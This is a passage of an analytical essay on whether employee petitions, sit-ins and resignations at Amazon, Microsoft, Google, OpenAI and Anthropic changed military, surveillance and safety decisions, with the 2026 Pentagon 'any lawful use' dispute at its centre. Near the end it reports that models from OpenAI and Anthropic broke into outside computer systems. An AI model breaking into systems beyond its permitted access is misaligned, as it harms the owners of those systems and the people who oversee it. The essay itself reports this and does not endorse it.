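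Outside researchers then gave the critics better evidence. The ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. In January 2019, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women about 31 percent of the time but made no such errors with lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the methods of both tests. That April, dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

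Amazon held out until June 10, 2020, when it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition. Two weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, and protests had spread across the country. IBM had given up general-purpose facial recognition two days before Amazon acted, and Microsoft followed a day after. Three competitors acted within four days, which suggests a common cause outside any one of them. The staff letter, by then two years old, may have made some executives more receptive, but the moratorium would probably have come without it.

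Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021. From the beginning, it had still let organizations use the service to find missing children and trafficking victims. In January 2024 reporters noticed that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition, which raised doubts about which agencies the moratorium covered. Police forces could also buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC.

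### Microsoft's Army headset

Microsoft won a $479 million contract in November 2018 to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The headset overlays digital images on the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to help soldiers detect and kill enemies faster. In February 2019 more than 50 employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract. Many HoloLens engineers had joined to build tools for architects, surgeons and game players, and they objected that Microsoft had made them weapons developers without asking.

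Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused within days, telling CNN that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Microsoft had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other projects, but this did not change the contract.

In 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to $22 billion worth of headsets over ten years. The project then ran into problems unrelated to the protest. Soldiers testing the headset complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and the display's glow could be visible from a distance. In February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand the program to Anduril, a weapons company, and to remain as its cloud supplier. Microsoft thus stopped developing the headset six years after its employees had asked it to, but that alone does not show that their protest succeeded.

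### Google and Project Nimbus

In 2021, Israel chose Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to its government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence services. However, training documents leaked in 2022 showed Google offering Israeli officials face detection and object tracking tools.

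In October 2021, staff at both companies published an anonymous letter asking their employers to pull out. The campaign grew after Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023. An *In These Times* photograph shows hundreds of protesters outside Google's San Francisco offices that December. On April 16, 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor as head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, and the organizers counted about 50 firings in all. Google said everyone it fired had helped disrupt its offices, but the organizers said some had only been standing nearby.

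In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, but Google kept its Nimbus contract. Breese profiles Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on using AI to save electricity and came to see this as "building the nice face of the devil". She felt hypocritical discussing such projects while nobody mentioned Nimbus.

There is no evidence that the sit-ins changed any service that Israel receives. The protest may have deterred Google from seeking similar contracts, but there is no public sign of that. The dismissals probably made the next protest harder, since Google lost committed organizers and other employees saw that they could be fired too.

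### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2024, Microsoft employees began a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service, to end all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. In October 2024, Microsoft dismissed two employees after they held a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. It dismissed more in 2025 for interrupting company events. In May 2025, the company announced that an internal and external review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers.

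On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft commissioned a new outside review on August 15. Protesters set up a camp at the company's headquarters on August 19 and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, on August 26. Police made arrests at both protests, and Microsoft dismissed several of the employees involved.

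Smith announced on September 25 that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The review had found evidence to support parts of the Guardian's report. Smith said Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the newspaper for information that the company could not have obtained itself because it does not read its customers' data. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

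### Why Microsoft acted and Google did not

Both companies faced long staff campaigns and responded with dismissals, so the protests alone cannot explain why only Microsoft cut off a customer. The newspaper report explains the timing much better. Microsoft disclosed no change to any Israeli contract during more than a year of petitions and disruptions, but it acted seven weeks after the report appeared. It had commissioned the second review before the camp and the occupation of Smith's office, so neither could have prompted that review.

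Microsoft disabled only the services connected with the reported surveillance, although the protesters had asked it to end the whole relationship. The breach of its terms explains this choice. Managers could present the decision as enforcing a rule that applied to every customer, without taking a position on the war. They could treat employees' months of objections that the contracts were immoral as a matter of opinion, but they found it harder to ignore evidence that a customer had broken a written rule.

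Google had less freedom to do the same. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their terms. Google said its ordinary policies applied. If the report was right, cutting off an Israeli ministry could have put Google in breach of contract, whereas Microsoft had kept the right to restrict its services. Reporters also had not shown that a particular unit was using Google's cloud for something Google prohibited.

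Microsoft's employees may still have had some influence. Their campaign had drawn attention to the contracts long before August and may have made it riskier for managers to dismiss the report. The journalists also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews with people inside the company and Israeli intelligence sources. Some staff may therefore have achieved more by supplying evidence than their colleagues did by occupying an office. Nobody outside can separate these effects, but the press report and the breach, unlike the protest, seem sufficient to explain most of what Microsoft did.

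The surveillance probably continued elsewhere. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Staff demand | Result | Other pressures | Durability | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (Google) | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | No renewal; pledge against AI weapons | Press and academics, largely prompted by staff | Google left in 2019; pledge ended in 2025 | Yes, mainly to Palantir |
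| Dragonfly (Google) | Openness, then cancellation | Canceled by July 2019 | Politicians, rights groups, need for Beijing's approval | No launch since | Censored rivals already served China |
| Rekognition (Amazon) | Stop sales to police | Refused in 2018; moratorium in 2020 | Outside tests, national protests, IBM's exit | Extended indefinitely in 2021, with gaps | Other suppliers available |
| Army headset (Microsoft) | Cancel the contract | Refused; larger order in 2021 | Technical faults, later | No staff gain to preserve | Anduril took over in 2025, for other reasons |
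| Project Nimbus (Google) | End the contract | Refused; about 50 dismissals | Contract terms favored continuing | No staff gain to preserve | None, as Google stayed |
| Israeli military unit (Microsoft) | End all Israeli military and government contracts | Some services disabled for one unit | Press report, breach of terms | Too recent to judge | Reported plan to move to Amazon |

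## Could staff limit military use of frontier models in 2026?

The protests of 2018 to 2025 concerned different customers and contracts, so it is hard to tell why some worked and others failed. The events of 2026 are easier to compare because the Pentagon asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the same "any lawful use" clause within a few months. Employees at all three companies worried about how the Pentagon might use their models. Anthropic refused the clause, OpenAI signed and then amended its contract, and Google signed despite a staff letter.

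### What the clause would allow

Developers usually set usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a government customer has to obey the law but not the developer's policy. The Pentagon already had contracts with AI developers when it began asking for this clause. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write the clause into AI contracts. His directive, quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

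Anthropic was willing to loosen its usage policy for the military but wanted to keep excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the Pentagon had no interest in either, saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). Since they still disagreed, the two sides probably meant different things by these terms.

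Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted some legal practices as surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. No team of analysts could read all of these records, but an AI model could combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population. Legal experts told Nolan that this is currently lawful, although in practice it would amount to mass surveillance. The clause would therefore have permitted something Anthropic wanted to rule out, even if the Pentagon had no plan to do it.

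The disagreement over weapons was similar. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The policy permits such weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can satisfy this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Such a weapon involves a human in Parnell's sense but is fully autonomous in Amodei's. The Pentagon can also change this policy, but it must notify Congress within 30 days.

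Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current models were not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability. An employee who opposed autonomous killing on principle could therefore count on Amodei's support only until the models became reliable enough.

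### Who decided that Anthropic would refuse

Some Anthropic employees had doubts about military work long before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a partnership to give American defense and intelligence agencies access to Claude. According to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), some employees asked whether there would be any accountability and whether Claude might help in operations that killed people. Amodei reassured them that the work was more mundane. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon.

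The crisis seems to have begun after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, reportedly with the help of Claude. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the Pentagon's side of the talks, wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause, and on February 26 Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" do so.

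Most of the evidence suggests that the refusal came from Anthropic's leaders. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails released in court show Amodei himself negotiating with Michael and holding to the same two limits. Amodei also said that the company's Pentagon contracts had never included either use. He was therefore defending Anthropic's existing terms, whereas Google's protesters in 2018 were asking their company to give something up. Common Dreams reported that several employees publicly praised Amodei's stand, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

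The engineers may still have narrowed Amodei's choices. Fortune (2026) reported that outside commentators speculated some would resign if the company gave in. Losing them could well have hurt Anthropic more than losing a contract worth at most $200 million. But because leaders and staff largely wanted the same thing, the refusal doesn't show who would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

Anthropic's later talks with the Pentagon may have been a better test of whether staff could limit military use. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that researchers had also complicated the company's efforts to strike a deal after the clash. If so, some staff resisted terms that their executives were ready to discuss. Curi devoted only one sentence to this and did not identify the researchers, explain their objections or mention any term that changed as a result.

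### What refusing cost

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

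Michael argued for the Pentagon that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a serious argument, because Americans elect their government but not Anthropic's executives or engineers, and commanders who rely on a model need to know that it will not refuse partway through an operation. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". However, it reshapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

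These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei accepted was its right, but weaker reasons for labeling Anthropic a security risk. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven when Google's employees protested against it, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than he had for Google's in 2018, according to Fortune (2026).

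Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that under this law the company's motives did not matter.

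The exclusion from Pentagon systems therefore still stands. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September, though *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) found that the administration was not entirely united on the company. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued in November that the court probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

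By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from the two disputed uses, but whether the military could use AI for them now depended on what the other companies had agreed to.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In the days before Hegseth's deadline, some Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. Earlier protests had mostly addressed one employer, which left the customer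 free to go elsewhere. The letter's signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed by February 27. The following Monday, The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported 691 signers from Google and 96 from OpenAI. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position. They asked for the same limits on Gemini. In March, employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

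The companies probably could not have formed a united front even before anyone signed the letter. In mid-February, a Pentagon official told Axios that one of the three companies other than Anthropic had already accepted the clause and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The letter also did not cover xAI, which went on to sign with the Pentagon. Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon could still have used xAI's frontier model, though it would have had less choice.

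OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first seemed to agree with the signatories. On February 26, according to Futurism, he wrote to staff that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these its "main red lines". He criticized the Pentagon's threats in a television interview the next day. But he was already negotiating his own deal, Hvylya reported, citing The Atlantic. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

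### What OpenAI changed in its contract

OpenAI maintained that its contract protected the same red lines by other means: it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. The contract wording it first published allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on existing rules for both disputed uses, and Amodei had considered those rules inadequate.

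Employees objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On March 2 he posted the changes on X:

- The Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- This includes deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal data bought from commercial sources.
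- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, may not use the service without a further change to the contract.

The second item directly addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described. The words "intentionally" and "deliberately" still leave room for argument about information the military collects while looking for something else. Altman announced no new limit on autonomous weapons.

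Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

Staff probably contributed to this change. Altman had addressed the announcement to employees before he reposted it publicly, so he evidently thought they needed an answer. But customers and outside lawyers were making the same complaint, and OpenAI changed the terms in about three days, too quickly for anyone to separate the groups' effects. The resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, could not have been a cause, because she resigned over the contract on March 7, after Altman had announced the new terms.

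Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI's critics too, because it showed that a company could say no and gave customers a rival product to switch to.

### Google's classified contract

When news leaked in April that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, roughly half a percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, whereas roughly 5 percent had signed the letter against Project Maven.

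Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote on X that Google could not veto military uses of its models, had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request, and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Legal experts largely agreed with Turner. Under the contract, Gemini "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but the experts Nolan cited said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect either limit. Bullock also concluded that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful. Staff who build Gemini's filters could therefore see the company undo their work for this one customer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at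 the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to do so. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried legal and business risks, as Anthropic's experience had shown. One critic inside DeepMind conceded that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried that the same terms might later apply to far more capable systems.

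Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had also objected to Project Nimbus, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). By then her objections went beyond military work, and in a letter urging colleagues to "stay human" she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. There is no public sign that her protest or Turner's changed the contract.

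Google did give up one military project that year. Bloomberg reported in April that it had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google blamed a lack of resources, but the decision reportedly followed an internal ethics review. If that is right, the reviewers may have succeeded where the petitioners failed, much as Google's privacy staff had with Dragonfly. The employees' letter against the Gemini contract cannot have caused the withdrawal, because they wrote it after Google had left the contest.

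### Why the three companies answered differently

Leaders' earlier promises made a large difference. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they feared that commercial pressure was diverting it from its mission, and their exclusions were in place before the dispute began. Altman had publicly stated his red lines only a day before OpenAI signed, so employees and customers could accuse him of breaking his word. Google had dropped its pledge against AI weapons a year earlier, so its critics had no promise to cite.

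OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon when the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was at its most public. Google signed two months later, and the anonymous DeepMind researcher suspected that the company was hoping people had moved on. Outsiders can easily miss such agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

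Many Google employees also did not know about the contract, and some had not heard of the letter, according to the DeepMind researcher. The company had circulated a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships but did not explicitly acknowledge the contract in it. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Project Maven, said Google had made organizing harder by closing internal forums after the protest against that project.

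The loss of these forums cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly 700 Google employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided" within days. That letter was national news, so people could learn of it without an internal network. The forums probably matter more when the press is not covering an issue.

Staff at both Google and OpenAI had less leverage because competitors were willing to take the work. When Google left Maven, it gave up a small contract and the government did not punish it. In 2026, a company that refused could expect to lose the work to a rival and might also be declared a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk that label. Executives can now cite these consequences to employees as a reason for signing, which they could not do in 2018.

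Leading AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. They are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. But signing a letter does not withhold any work from an employer. Liguori withheld her work, though she acted alone.

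## What do resignations change?

Resignations can affect an AI lab in four ways. The lab permanently loses the work of an engineer who resigns, but a large company can usually hire somebody else to do it. People who leave can also inform the public, or found a rival that works differently. And when a critic leaves, the lab has one fewer dissenter, which can make life easier for the managers they were arguing with.

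The people who resigned over Project Maven left during a petition that many more people signed, and those who resigned over the Pentagon contracts of 2026 left after their employers had settled the terms, so neither group shows much about what resigning achieves by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic offer better cases.

### The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 after disagreements over how the company should handle safety as its models grew more powerful. Several colleagues followed, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. His sister Daniela had also been a vice president, but others in the group were researchers and engineers, such as Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that people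 with their own should pursue it.

Founding Anthropic let these people adopt rules that most of them could only have proposed at OpenAI, a power no petition could have given them. Claude's constitution and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause both depended on their being in charge. Their departure did not visibly slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than two years later.

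In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has also made its rivals safer through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt its published safety techniques and match its practices to avoid losing talent. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Hirschman thought management learned little from a silent departure, but these recruits explain their choice to the employers they reject.

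This is the chief executive's own account, but the dates of some safety policies fit it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI and Google might have written similar policies without Anthropic. An independent testing group, now called METR, had helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to such tests, and the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

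Some of Anthropic's former staff think it has done more to intensify the race. Shaya Zarkesh joined in 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) as desirable. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic sped up the field by releasing better models and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers also benefited through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

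Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's justification for its speed gives it a reason to think badly of its competitors. The company says it must lead because it doesn't trust others to, so trusting them more would make its acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh fears that this distrust has hampered cooperation between labs and between countries.

Anthropic did not start the race. By its own account, it had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google rushed out Bard in response to ChatGPT, before Anthropic had a public product. Once Anthropic caught up, though, the other leading labs had one more strong competitor to fear if they delayed a model. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

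Both claims are probably right, but in different cases. Rivals readily copied practices that required little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework. Competition matters most when safety would mean months of delay or lost customers, and Anthropic's example has had less influence in those cases. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to stop training and cited its competitors, which were themselves under pressure partly from Anthropic.

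### The threat that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board gave staff no examples. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then announced it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI lab.

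On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to quit and join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

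The employees' threat to resign probably changed the board's decision. Investors alone had failed to persuade the board by Sunday, and it gave in the day after the letter. OpenAI depended on people who knew how to train its models, and no board could have replaced nearly all of them at once. Microsoft had also said it had jobs for everyone, so the employees could leave without losing their income or their colleagues.

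The signatures are a poor guide to what employees thought of Altman's approach to safety. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Business Insider reported that December that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft and some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

The letter demanded a different board and the return of two executives, not changes to any product, so no product changed. Altman, Microsoft and the investors wanted much the same thing, whereas a petition against a product usually sets staff against all of them. Staff could also agree on the demand easily because everyone's job and shares were at stake. AI researchers disagree widely about which risks matter most, so a letter demanding limits on GPT-4 would have attracted far fewer signatures. Microsoft would also have been very unlikely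 to offer jobs to people who were striking against a model it was selling.

If anything, the episode weakened a possible check on OpenAI's products. The two directors most associated with concern about AI risk, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Their successors knew they could lose the company if they dismissed Altman, which would make it harder to overrule him about a launch. However, the staff had not overturned a decision to stop a dangerous model. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

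### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher. It had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over the four years. That amount was fixed, so the team's share of the total would have fallen as the company bought more chips, even if OpenAI had kept its promise. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to this amount, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

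On May 14, 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. Leike wrote three days later that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for crucial research. He said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several other members of the team had already left, and OpenAI had dismissed two in April over an alleged leak. The company dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

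Much of the research survived. In June OpenAI published the team's work on finding recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, and research on a model that helps people spot errors in ChatGPT's code. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead a team working on the same problems. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over responsibility for alignment, followed him there in August. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

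OpenAI lost two people with enough standing to demand resources for safety. Hirschman had warned that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization loses the people most likely to complain. The loss may have been modest here, because by Leike's account the complaints were already failing. The team had not got the chips it was promised, even with a co-founder on its side, and might not have got them if the two had stayed.

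Leaving publicly may even have achieved something that staying had not. On May 28, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which later twice asked for a delay. The departures probably contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also facing criticism over the exit agreements it made departing staff sign, and it announced the committee together with the start of training for its next frontier model.

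Some people also become critics only after they leave. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while working there but did not see the extent of their own motivated reasoning until they left and talked to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Few people leave Anthropic, so few colleagues have had the same experience. Zarkesh had already left by the time they could make the full argument, so they had to make it in an open letter.

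### The resignations of February 2026

Two researchers left within days of each other in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the departures as a warning from people responsible for the labs' guardrails, but the two researchers had quite different reasons for leaving.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to spend time on poetry. The letter named no product or decision that Anthropic should change, so the company had nothing specific to answer.

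Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertising in ChatGPT and explained her objections in the New York Times. People had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they had revealed. She proposed alternatives, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidize free access for others. Readers could judge her complaint for themselves, unlike Sharma's. But OpenAI wanted the revenue and went ahead with the test.

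### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted more fear in private than in public. Calcalist quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

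Coxon gave up a good deal of money to say this. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his first shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, which helped answer the suspicion that warnings of doom are marketing. He did keep his OpenAI shares.

Coxon's evidence was more limited than the tone of his posts might suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do. He did not work on safety, and critics said he had been at the company for as little as six weeks. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought both labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did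 not call it fake. It also reports that he thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

The most informative statement came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on course to find one. The percentage is a personal estimate, not an experimental result, but the admission about the plan is more informative because Hubinger leads the work.

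Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the technology blogger paddo. Leike's announcement in 2024 had about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. View counts overstate the number of people reached, because one person can view a post several times, but they allow a rough comparison.

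Paddo attributes the difference to the current employees who backed Coxon. Besides Hubinger, two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for extreme caution. That support must have helped, but the subject was already in the news. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Coxon had also prepared the announcement, and the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post.

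### Did the resignation cause Amodei's essay?

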